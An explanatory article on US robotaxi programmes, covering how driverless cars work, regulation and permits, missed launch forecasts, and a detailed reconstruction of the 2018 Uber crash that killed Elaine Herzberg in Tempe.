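# Self-driving cars: what happened to Uber, Cruise, Zoox and Waymo

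## What a driverless car is and who oversees it

A driverless car is a road vehicle that drives itself, with no one aboard responsible for the driving. Its automated driving system, or ADS, consists of the sensors, computers and software that together do all of the driving while the system is on. A robotaxi is a car that an ADS drives and that carries passengers on request.

Four American programmes set out to build robotaxi businesses. Uber, the ride-hailing company, opened a self-driving unit in Pittsburgh in 2015 and sold it in 2020 to Aurora, another developer. In 2016 General Motors bought Cruise, a San Francisco start-up founded in 2013, and in December 2024 it stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis. Zoox, founded in 2014 and owned by Amazon since 2020, carries passengers on a small scale in a vehicle of its own design. Waymo began inside Google in 2009 and is now a subsidiary of Google's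 parent company, Alphabet. It runs about 4,000 cars in more than a dozen US metropolitan areas.

Uber, Cruise, Zoox and Waymo all drew on people who had taken part in races for driverless vehicles held by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The first two races, in 2004 and 2005, were in the Mojave Desert, and the third, in 2007, was on mock city streets at a disused air base. No vehicle finished in 2004, and five finished in 2005. Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, the universities that did best, trained many of the engineers who later built the commercial systems.

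### How the system drives

An ADS repeats four steps many times a second. Suppose one is driving a car at 25 mph along a city street. A delivery van has stopped in the bicycle lane 110 feet ahead, and a cyclist 66 feet ahead is riding toward it at 10 mph.

The system first detects and classifies what is around the car. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance by timing pulses of laser light) supply raw data, which software turns into a list of objects, each with a position, a speed and a label. Here the list includes a stationary van and a moving cyclist.

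Next it predicts where each object will go over the next few seconds. The van will probably stay where it is. The cyclist will most likely swing left around it into the car's lane. At their current speeds, the car gains 22 feet on the cyclist every second and would draw level, beside the van, in three seconds.

The system then plans a path for the car. It could pass the cyclist before the van, move over towards oncoming traffic, or follow the cyclist until the bicycle lane is clear, and it picks the last. This planning covers only the next few seconds. Choosing the streets that lead to the destination is a separate and much easier job, similar to what a phone's map app does.

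Last, the system steers and brakes. Gentle braking, at about a sixth of the force of gravity, slows the car to the cyclist's speed with 22 feet left between them. The sensors send new data many times during the braking, and if the cyclist stops instead of swinging out, the system changes its plan.

Prediction matters because it gives the car time to brake. If the software had foreseen the swerve one second later, the car would have had to brake twice as hard to keep the same gap. Mistakes in classifying objects also cause mistakes in prediction and planning. If the software labels the cyclist as a fixed object, it predicts the wrong path and leaves the cyclist no room. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon, argues in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), a study of a Cruise crash, that good sensors and fast reactions offer only the possibility of safety, and that the software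 must also classify and track objects reliably.

### Level 4 and the operational design domain

The industry grades driving automation on a scale from 0 to 5, maintained by the engineering association SAE International. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines each level by how the driving is divided between the person and the system. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while a human driver supervises throughout. At Level 3, the system does all the driving but may require a person in the driver's seat to take over, with at least several seconds' notice. A Level 4 system must handle its own failures and bring the car to a safe halt without human help, but it operates only within set places and conditions. Level 5 removes those limits. All four programmes were aiming at Level 4.

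An SAE level describes the role the designers intend for the system, not how well it performs that role, and the SAE document sets no performance requirements. A company can therefore call a car Level 4 while the car still makes elementary mistakes, and can keep a person at the wheel to catch them.

A driverless system's operational design domain is the roads, areas, speeds, weather and times of day that engineers designed it for. For example, California's first permit for paid driverless rides, issued in June 2022 by the CPUC, the state commission that regulates paid passenger transport, allowed Cruise to run 30 cars on selected San Francisco streets. The cars could drive at up to 30 mph between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., but not in heavy rain, fog or smoke, or in hail, sleet or snow.

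A company's domain can differ from city to city. Waymo had opened freeways to its cars in five of its 13 operating areas by November 2026, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a manufacturer must certify that its cars cannot drive themselves outside the domain it has declared.

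Road conditions can change within the area where a driverless car is designed to operate, such as when crews dig up the road, police close a lane or a lorry sheds its load. SAE International counts an unannounced construction site as something a Level 4 car may meet within its domain, so setting a boundary does not ensure that the car can handle everything inside it.

### From a supervised test to a paid ride

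In a supervised test, a safety driver sits at the wheel. The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires this person to hold the proper licence, watch the road, supervise the system and be able to take control immediately. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, uses the term "vehicle operator". The job is hard to do well because the driver has less to do as the system improves. In 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver aboard struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona.

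In a driverless test, the car has no safety driver. Members of the public may ride along, but in California the company may not charge them. Only a paid driverless service lets members of the public hail a car and pay a fare to ride with nobody at the wheel.

California issues separate permits for these stages. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) allows the car on the road, and the CPUC allows the company to carry passengers in it. The CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs* describes the passenger stages, including paid rides with a safety driver still aboard, a stage that is easy to miss in announcements.

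| Stage | At the wheel | DMV permit | CPUC permit, if carrying passengers | Fares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised test | Safety driver | Drivered testing | Drivered pilot | No |
| Driverless test | Nobody | Driverless testing | Driverless pilot | No |
| Paid supervised service | Safety driver | Deployment | Drivered deployment | Yes |
| Paid driverless service | Nobody | Deployment | Driverless deployment | Yes |

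In February 2022, the CPUC gave both Cruise and Waymo permits for paid rides with a safety driver. Cruise got its driverless permit about three months later.

The rules California adopted in April 2026 require companies to complete these steps in order. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the maker of an ordinary-sized car must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before applying for deployment. It must also submit a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

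Fifty thousand miles of driving is enough to reveal a fault that recurs every few hundred miles, but it provides almost no information about the risk of death, because American drivers are involved in only a little more than one fatality per 100 million miles. Comparing an ADS with human drivers takes far more driving and a human benchmark, which is the crash rate of human drivers on comparable roads.

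A robotaxi drives many empty miles, meaning miles with no passenger aboard, on its way to a pickup, a charger or a depot. Companies can ignore these miles during testing, but they matter in paid service because they cost money and earn none.

### When the car cannot go on

Remote assistance is advice or information that a person elsewhere sends to a driverless car when its automated driving system (ADS) needs help. The ADS still does all of the driving, even while it follows the advice. In an example from SAE International, a car stops before a large object in its lane, and an assistant looks through the cameras, recognises an empty bag and tells the system to proceed. Someone who steers or brakes from a distance is a remote driver, which is a different job in both the SAE scheme and California's rules.

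Because driverless cars can ask remote assistants for help, human error can still affect how they drive. On 12 January 2026, in Austin, Texas, a Waymo car with nobody inside stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. Its automated driving system asked an assistant in Novi, Michigan, whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant replied "No", although the bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, and the car drove past without hitting anyone. These are the preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

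If a trip cannot or should not continue, a Level 4 car must reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Depending on the failure, the car may pull on to the shoulder, drive back to a depot or halt in its lane. Koopman points out that, despite the name, the stop need not carry the least possible risk.

A driverless car can cause harm by stopping or by manoeuvring to a stop. A car stopped in a live lane may block a fire engine. In the Cruise crash that Koopman studied, the car ran over a pedestrian and stopped. It then pulled away to reach its minimal risk condition and dragged her about 20 feet, because the software had not detected that she was underneath.

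### Who oversees what

Two federal bodies are involved in overseeing driverless cars. One, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), regulates vehicle safety and investigates suspected defects. Manufacturers must file a recall when their products have a safety defect. For an automated driving system (ADS), this is usually a software recall, in which the company sends NHTSA a formal defect notice and fixes the fault by updating the software, often without bringing any cars into a garage.

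NHTSA also collects crash reports. Its Standing General Order, in force since 2021, requires manufacturers and operators of vehicles with an ADS to report crashes that meet set criteria, and each report must cover what happened before, during and after the impact. After Cruise omitted from its reports that its car had dragged a pedestrian, NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty and two years of closer supervision. NHTSA warns that its crash totals may count the same crash more than once.

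The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates selected crashes, determines their probable cause and recommends changes. It has "no official enforcement or regulatory powers", according to the legal reference entry *National Transportation Safety Board*, so its influence depends on the quality of its findings and on whether others are willing to act on them.

Both NHTSA and the NTSB became involved after Waymo cars passed stopped school buses in Austin. NHTSA opened a defect inquiry in October 2025 after reports of cars doing this, and in December Waymo notified the agency of a software recall covering 3,067 vehicles. The car that passed the bus on 12 January did so a month after that notice. The NTSB is investigating that incident and similar ones, with the school district and Waymo as parties to the investigation, and intends to issue recommendations.

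States decide whether driverless cars may operate, and in California a robotaxi company needs approval from both the DMV and the CPUC. In August 2026 the CPUC approved Waymo's expansion to the rest of the Bay Area and much of Southern California, months after the DMV had approved the same territory (Maxwell, 2026, *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*).

The DMV can also take permission away, as it did when it suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023. The 2026 rules let it instead cap a company's fleet or restrict where, how fast and in what weather the cars drive. Police can now issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when a car with no driver to ticket breaks a traffic law. Companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds and direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official's message.

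The DMV can restrict a company immediately, before finishing an investigation, if it finds an "imminent hazard", which the rules define as a condition substantially likely to lead to severe injury in the meantime. It used this power in November 2026, when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California after they had repeatedly entered active construction zones. The ban stands until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026). The order applies only in California, but Waymo also paused its freeway rides in every other city.

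## Launch dates announced and launch dates met

Years before California issued its first permit for paid driverless rides in 2022, executives announced dates by which such rides would be common. Most of those dates passed with no service running, and the fleets that did appear were a small fraction of the forecast size.

### The promises and the outcomes

In March 2015 Chris Urmson, who led the Google project that became Waymo, told the TED conference in Vancouver that his 11-year-old son could get a driving licence in four and a half years, and that his team was committed to making sure this did not happen. According to 9to5Google's *Google aiming to have its self-driving car on the market by 2020*, Urmson was aiming for a launch by 2020. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in October 2020, about a year after the boy could have qualified for a licence, but only in part of the Phoenix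 suburbs.

The table gives the other main forecasts. Delays run from the end of the promised year.

| Promise | Outcome | Delay or share delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Urmson, March 2015: on the market by 2020 | Driverless rides for the public in one area, October 2020 | On time, in part of one metropolitan area |
| GM, November 2017: robotaxi service in dense cities in 2019 | Cruise won its permit for paid driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022 | 2.5 years |
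| Uber, November 2017: up to 24,000 Volvos between 2019 and 2021 | Uber sold the programme in December 2020, having run no driverless taxis | None |
| Waymo, March 2018: up to 20,000 Jaguars in the first two years of production | About 4,000 cars of all models in late 2026 | At most 20%, six years on |
| Waymo, May 2018: up to 62,000 Chrysler minivans | Fewer than 1,000 before Waymo retired the model in 2023 | Under 2% |
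| Zoox, 2018: robotaxi service in 2020 | First rides for the public, free of charge, in September 2025 | Almost 5 years |
| Tesla's Elon Musk, April 2019: over a million robotaxis in 2020 | About 1,300 in December 2026 | 0.13%, six years on |
| Cruise, 2021 and 2022: revenue of $1 billion in 2025 and $50 billion a year by 2030 | GM stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024 | None |

The vehicle orders were for "up to" a stated number of cars, so neither Uber nor Waymo had promised to take the full number. Both companies still presented the orders as a measure of what was coming. Waymo and Jaguar said that 20,000 cars could serve a million trips a day, or 50 per car. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, reports that Waymo now provides more than half a million paid rides a week with roughly 4,000 cars, or about 18 a day per car. Waymo had therefore overestimated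 both the number of cars and the number of trips each would make.

In July 2019, Dan Ammann, then chief executive of GM's Cruise, announced that its service would not open that year as planned because the company wanted to do far more testing first. When the paid service opened, it was limited to 30 cars at night, yet Cruise was by then forecasting billions in revenue. Mathews (2024) reported in *With General Motors pulling the plug on Cruise* that the business cost GM $1.3 billion in 2024 and brought in little.

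### Why the dates came out too early

Nearly all the forecasters guessed too early. Uncertainty alone would have led some of them to guess too late. The estimates were biased partly by a mistake about the engineering and partly because companies gained from naming an early date.

The engineering mistake was treating a good demonstration as a sign that a service was close. In October 2015 Google let Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, ride alone in one of its cars on public streets in Austin. The trip went well, but members of the public in Phoenix could not call a driverless car until five years later.

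A self-driving car can look nearly finished and still be far from usable. Fortune (2025) described a tracker to which Tesla owners upload faults they encounter while supervising Full Self-Driving, the company's driver-assistance software. In mid-2025 it recorded a critical takeover, where the driver had to step in, roughly every 340 miles. The figure is rough because it comes from volunteers' reports of mixed city and highway driving. At that rate, a ten-mile demonstration would go cleanly 97 times in 100, and more often if the company chose and rehearsed the route. But a fleet with the same fault rate and nobody in the driver's seat would need someone to step in about 11,500 times a week if it covered the 3.9 million driverless miles that Waymo averaged weekly in the second quarter of 2026 (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*).

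Progress also slows as testing continues, which developers can easily miss. Engineers meet the common situations first and fix them quickly, so early improvement looks steep. The remaining problems are rarer and take longer to find. A hundred test cars each driving 100 miles a day will meet a once-in-a-million-miles event about every 100 days, and the engineers must then wait for a similar event to learn whether their fix works on the road. For an event ten times rarer, the wait is nearly three years. Simulation and closed tracks shorten the wait, but only for events that somebody has thought of. Waymo had driven more than 270 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026, by Lambert's account, and its cars were still entering construction zones that autumn.

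Google's engineers knew that rare events mattered. Urmson's 2015 talk included a clip of a woman in an electric wheelchair chasing a duck around the road, and Waymo's *Scenes from the street, June 2015* (2015) pointed readers to the part of the talk on handling "both the expected and the rare". But the team misjudged how many such cases there were and how long it would take to show that the car could handle them.

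Several of the forecasters later said much the same about themselves. In March 2016 Urmson told an audience in Austin that the technology might be three years away or thirty, and that both were partly true, because it would come first to places with easy roads and good weather. That was a better forecast than the one he had given a year earlier, and it fits what happened. Jim Hackett, then Ford's chief executive, admitted in April 2019 that the company, which had promised a car for ride-hailing by 2021, had overestimated how soon self-driving cars would arrive. John Krafcik, who ran Waymo when it placed the Jaguar and minivan orders, told the *Financial Times* in January 2021 that the task was harder than putting a rocket into orbit, because a car has to drive safely over and over again.

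Musk has given two explanations for Tesla's delays. In 2020 he said the technology was on course and that regulatory approval was the great unknown. That explanation does not hold up well, because Texas had allowed driverless cars on its roads since 2017 and Tesla did not start a service there until 2025. In July 2021 he wrote that "nothing has more degrees of freedom than reality" and that he had not expected the problem to be so hard.

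Companies also had incentives to announce early dates, one of which was recruitment. Google's *Q&A with Chris Urmson, Head of the Self-Driving Car Project* (2015) repeated Urmson's aim that his son would not need a licence. It appeared on a blog that Google wrote for students, whom it hoped to hire. Good engineers were scarce, and a project expected to change the world in five years was more attractive to them than one that might take fifteen.

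Money is the more obvious motive for announcing early dates. GM presented its plan for a 2019 launch at an investor event. Six months later SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, agreed to put $2.25 billion into Cruise but held back $1.35 billion of it until the cars were ready for commercial use. GM's shares rose about 13% that day. Musk made his forecast of a million robotaxis at an investor event on 22 April 2019, and ten days later Tesla sought to raise more than $2 billion from investors. Both companies had a reason to name an early date and little to lose by missing it, though the timing does not prove that either named a date earlier than it expected to meet.

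It is hard to separate the two causes from public statements alone, but private ones help a little. Court papers from Waymo's trade-secrets suit against Uber, made public in 2019, included internal Uber plans from 2016 that envisaged as many as 75,000 self-driving cars within about three years. Uber did not write those plans to impress shareholders, so they suggest that much of the early optimism was sincere, although managers asking for a budget also have reasons to be hopeful. Sincerity is a weaker excuse for forecasts made after the difficulty was plain. Musk admitted in 2021 that he had misjudged the problem, but in July 2025 he told investors that Tesla would probably offer robotaxi rides to half the US population by the end of that year.

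### Tesla's service in late 2026

At the end of 2025, Tesla was running robotaxis only in Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area, with an employee in the car in both places. The Austin service had opened that June with 10 to 12 Model Y cars, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. In Austin, the employee sat in the front seat and could reach some of the controls. Tesla began removing these monitors from the cars in early 2026. For a time it put them in a second car that followed the robotaxi, according to Electrek's *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*, and later it stopped using most of them.

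By November 2026 Tesla was carrying passengers in eight cities in Texas and Florida: Austin, Dallas, Fort Worth, Houston, San Antonio, Miami, Orlando and Tampa. Kothari explains in *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas* that Tesla also runs cars in the Bay Area, but with a driver supervising each one.

Most cars in the fleet are ordinary Model Ys. Since September Tesla has also run the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, first in Austin and then in Dallas, with Miami due to follow on 10 December. The lack of controls makes a Cybercab awkward to retrieve when it gets stuck. Musk told shareholders on 3 December that Tesla staff currently move stuck cars remotely, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). If they steer the cars, that counts as remote driving. NHTSA has sent Tesla 21 questions about how it certified that the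 Cybercab meets federal safety standards, with answers due by 30 October, according to 苏's *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (2026).

Tesla's service is growing fast from a small base. In the week ending 18 October, its cars drove 438,000 miles in Austin with no monitor aboard, more than Waymo's weekly average of 406,000 there. Musk said the race "was never a real contest". Lambert points out that Musk had compared Tesla's best week with Waymo's average for April to June. Across all cities, Tesla's best week was 558,000 miles, about a seventh of Waymo's weekly average.

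On 2 December Tesla announced a total of 10 million autonomous miles, without saying whether that included supervised driving. Its driverless total at the end of September was a little under 2 million. To reach 10 million on driverless miles alone, it would have had to average nearly 900,000 a week for the next nine weeks. Weekly growth of 10% or more could have brought it close, but the 10 million may well include supervised miles.

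There is little evidence on safety. By mid-February 2026 Tesla had reported 14 crashes in Austin over an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000, according to EVXL's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026). EVXL compared this with a human rate of one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles. The comparison is unfair to Tesla because robotaxi companies must report minor bumps that human drivers would not report to the police. But a monitor was aboard for most of those miles and may have prevented other crashes, so Tesla's rate without one could be higher.

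In mid-2026, Tesla claimed "zero notable incidents" in 380,000 unsupervised miles, as Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* reported. Ashok Elluswamy, who heads Tesla's AI work, took the record as support for driving with cameras alone, without lidar or radar. Even if the claim is accurate, 380,000 miles is far too few to settle that argument, because at the human crash rate EVXL used, average drivers would have almost an even chance of covering that distance without a police-reported crash.

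### Forecasts still open

Tesla's targets for 2026 were more modest than its earlier ones, and it came closer to meeting them. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the company wanted to add seven operating areas by the end of June: Dallas, Houston, Phoenix, Miami, Orlando, Tampa and Las Vegas. By early December, five of the seven had service. Tesla had also added Fort Worth and San Antonio, and Musk told shareholders that Las Vegas and Arizona were next, according to *特斯拉股东大会划重点* (刘, 2026). According to the same report, Musk expected in January that China would approve Full Self-Driving in February, but in December he was still hoping for approval that month.

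Tesla is still far from its larger numbers. Musk has spoken of two million Cybercabs in the United States, and the pay package that shareholders approved in November 2025 includes a target of one million robotaxis in operation, this time over ten years. To reach that target, the present fleet of about 1,300 would have to grow more than 750-fold. The fleet count comes from a crowd-sourced tracker and includes cars that still have supervising drivers.

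Waymo has set a dated target for rides, but its target for cars comes from press reports. DiMauro (2026) wrote in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* on 19 October that the company planned to go from 4,000 cars to 20,000 by the end of 2027, using part of a $5 billion loan. Collins (2026), covering that story for Reuters in *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports*, adds a target of 8,000 by the end of 2026. Both fleet figures come from unnamed people familiar with the plan, and Waymo had not commented when Reuters published.

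Waymo would have to add cars much faster than it did over the past year to reach either number. Its school-bus recall in December 2025 covered 3,067 vehicles. If that was roughly the whole fleet, Waymo added about 100 cars a month from then until October. It would need to add more than 50 a day to reach 8,000 by New Year. To reach 20,000 by the end of 2027, it would need to add about 1,100 a month from October, eleven times the recent rate.

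The case for believing the later date is that Waymo now has the loan, hundreds of thousands of paid rides a week and two new vehicle models, whereas in 2018 it ordered minivans and Jaguars before it had a paying customer. Stumpf reports that Hyundai plans to build "tens of thousands" of Ioniq 5 robotaxis for Waymo, and that vans from the Chinese maker Zeekr have begun service in three cities. Hyundai's figure is still a plan, as the 62,000 minivans were. Waymo has also expanded more slowly than planned. In February it was in six metropolitan areas and meant to open in 20 more cities during the year, but by October it was in 15 altogether.

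In October 2025, Waymo's co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana set a target of one million paid rides a week by the end of 2026. At the present rate of about 125 rides a week per car, that would take 8,000 cars, so Waymo is unlikely to meet the ride target if it misses its fleet target. Weekly rides rose from just over 400,000 in February 2026 to just over 500,000 in October. To meet the target on time, Waymo would have to add about five times as many weekly rides in ten weeks as it added in the previous eight months, and since November it has had to do so without freeways.

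## Uber's test car and the death of Elaine Herzberg, 2018

On 18 March 2018, four months after Uber announced its Volvo order, one of its Volvo XC90 test cars hit Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, at 9:58 p.m. The car was travelling at 39 mph under the control of Uber's automated driving system (ADS). Herzberg died at the scene, the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was unhurt.

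The fullest account of the crash is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Investigators used the automated driving system's logs, video from inside and outside the car, Vasquez's phone records and interviews with Uber staff.

### The last 5.6 seconds

The car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test loop and had been driving itself for 19 minutes. The road was dry and had street lighting. The car was in the right-hand lane, and Herzberg was crossing from its left, 380 feet short of the nearest crosswalk.

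The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away, and the system tracked her from then on. But the software never classified her as a pedestrian, and it did not predict that she would be in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before it hit her.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
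| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (unknown object) | Static |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between static and the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |
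| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The car slowed slightly towards the end because it was going to turn right at the next junction, not because of Herzberg.

The wrong predictions resulted from two rules. First, the software assigned likely goals to objects based on their labels. It expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane, but it gave an object labelled "other" no goal and assumed it would stay where it was. Second, the software used an object's earlier positions, its tracking history, to work out where the object was heading, but discarded that history whenever the label changed.

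Each time the software changed Herzberg's label, it therefore stopped using her earlier positions and usually predicted that she would stand still. When it kept a label long enough to build up some history, it predicted that she would travel up the left lane, as a car or a cyclist would. Neither prediction put her in front of the Volvo. Her recorded positions showed her moving steadily across the road, but the software never used enough of them together to detect this.

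Correctly labelling Herzberg as a pedestrian would have solved only part of the problem, because Uber's software did not treat crossing the road as a possible goal for a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could still use a pedestrian's measured movement to predict a crossing, but only while it kept labelling the person a pedestrian.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software again labelled Herzberg an unknown, static object, now partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her to the right. That would have worked if she had stopped, but she was also walking to the right. By 1.2 seconds, the car no longer had room to pass her, and the system detected an emergency.

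It then withheld braking for one second. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alert and started a plan to slow down gradually. Vasquez took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

### Why Uber chose these rules

Most of these rules make sense on their own. For example, nearly all vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane travel along it. The NTSB gives no reason for discarding the tracking history, but a plausible one is that a changed label can mean the sensors have confused two objects, in which case the old positions would be misleading.

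The braking rules were a response to false alarms. Software under development often detects hazards that do not exist, and a car that brakes hard for nothing on a 45 mph road can cause a rear-end crash. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not say how many of those 25 followed needless braking.

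Uber therefore limited the ADS's braking to 7 m/s² (0.71 times the acceleration due to gravity) and its jerk, the rate at which braking builds up, to 5 m/s³. If avoiding a collision would take more than either limit allowed, the system classed the situation as an emergency and suppressed braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". During that second, the system checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the safety driver could take over.

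Once the second was up, the car braked as hard as its limits allowed if that could still prevent a collision. If it could not, the car sounded the alert and slowed gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

The system did not warn Vasquez when the suppression began. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* describes an alert at that point, but according to the NTSB, the only alert came a second later.

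Volvo had also fitted the car with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the car's brake module had no way to prioritize competing commands.

Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system switched on, in 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in a good result. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, got similar results on a test track, where an XC90 either missed a dummy pushing a bicycle or hit it much more slowly.

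Volvo's automatic braking was off and Uber's was held back, so the only remaining protection was the safety driver, who would have to notice the danger without a warning.

### The stopping distance

A car's stopping distance is the square of its speed divided by twice its deceleration. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 44.8 mph, or 20 metres per second. Braking at Uber's limit of 7 m/s², it needed 20² ÷ (2 × 7), or about 29 metres (94 feet), to stop. It was then about 74 metres (243 feet) from the point of impact, more than two and a half times that distance.

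This calculation does not include the time the brakes took to build up. Under Uber's jerk limit of 5 m/s³, the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach full permitted braking, which raises the stopping distance to about 42 metres. By its logged speeds, the car was still about 48 metres away 2.5 seconds before impact. Even within Uber's limits, it could have stopped in time if the software had predicted Herzberg's path at least a little over two seconds before the crash.

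With 1.2 seconds left, the car could no longer stop within those limits, but it could still slow down. It was travelling at 19.3 metres per second and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. If it had immediately braked at 7 m/s², again ignoring build-up, the square of its impact speed would have been 19.3² − (2 × 7 × 22), or about 64. Its impact speed would therefore have been about 8 metres per second, or 18 mph, instead of 39 mph. It would also have arrived about 0.4 seconds later, giving Herzberg time to walk another two feet. The car hit her slightly to the right of its centre as she walked to the right, so even a short delay would have improved her chances.

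But the 18 mph figure is the best case. With the jerk limit in force, the car would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph, so removing the one-second suppression would have done little unless Uber had also let the brakes come on faster. After the crash, Uber raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³, which by the same calculation gives an impact at about 23 mph.

The car could brake harder than Uber allowed. Tempe police measured an average deceleration of 0.92 g on that stretch of road, enough to stop the car in about 21 metres from its speed 1.2 seconds before impact. The brakes would have taken a few tenths of a second to reach full force, so the car would probably still have hit Herzberg, but at a much lower speed.

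### The safety driver

The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, just as Herzberg entered the left lane, and a driver watching the road would have seen her from there. The NTSB found that such a driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend. That estimate looks cautious because it appears to subtract the 2.1 seconds needed to stop from the time to impact, although a braking car takes longer than an unbraked one to cover the same distance. A calculation based on distance gives the driver about 2.6 seconds.

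It is harder to judge how early a driver could have seen Herzberg. Four nights after the crash, police drove the same car towards an officer who stood at the spot in dark clothes, holding a bicycle. The driver could see the officer from 637 feet away, but was driving at 5 mph and knew where to look. Herzberg appears in the car's video only about two seconds before impact, though investigators who stood at the site at night found the road much better lit than it looks in the video.

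Vasquez looked towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads that night. Her longest unbroken glance lasted 26.5 seconds, one lap before the crash on the same stretch of Mill Avenue. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. The final glance began six seconds before the crash and ended about one second before it.

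Accounts differ on what Vasquez was looking at. Her account with a video service streamed a television show throughout the trip, and investigators concluded that she had put her personal phone in the console and was watching it. Vasquez first told the NTSB that this phone was in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's log has no input from her at that time. Her lawyers later said she was reading work messages on a company phone on her knee while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat, according to Newsday (2023).

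The NTSB attributed Vasquez's inattention to automation complacency, the tendency of people who supervise a reliable machine to stop checking it properly. Researchers have found it in air traffic control, aviation and simulated industrial plants. It tends to get worse as the machine improves, because people who rarely see a failure become less able to spot one. Vasquez had completed this loop 73 times with the car driving itself. On the night of the crash, the system had asked her to take over once, and she had handed control back within 13 seconds.

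The industry already knew that people supervising a self-driving car may stop paying attention. In 2013 Google let employees commute in its test cars on condition that they watched the road. Some typed on their phones or fell asleep, and Google ended the trial within weeks, as Wired's *'I'm the Operator'* (2022) recounts. Google concluded that it had to remove the human from driving altogether.

### The decisions behind the test programme

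Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car. One watched the road, and the other sat in the passenger seat with a laptop and recorded the system's mistakes. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, who took notes on a dashboard tablet. The company told the NTSB that the tablet had simplified the work and that the change let it run more cars. Some employees told Wired they had heard that the aim was to spread labour costs over more miles, but Uber denies that cost was a factor.

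Uber switched to lone safety drivers while managers were pushing for more test miles. Former employees remember orders to "crush miles", and by late 2017 Uber was reporting 84,000 autonomous miles a week. Jonathan Barentine, who trained the safety drivers, told Wired that companies normally put a lone driver only in cars with more mature software, and that his colleagues in training were very uneasy.

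Uber banned phones at the wheel and had a camera pointed at each safety driver, but supervisors rarely checked the footage, and usually only after someone had reported a possible breach. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 drivers using phones, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Because checks were rare, others probably went uncaught. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed video of Vasquez before the crash. She had no disciplinary record and had received a performance award in late 2017.

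Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, an operations manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, emailed executives and lawyers to say that some drivers in the car programme seemed poorly trained and that cars had been damaged nearly every other day in February. He urged them to put a second person back in each car and to cut the fleet sharply.

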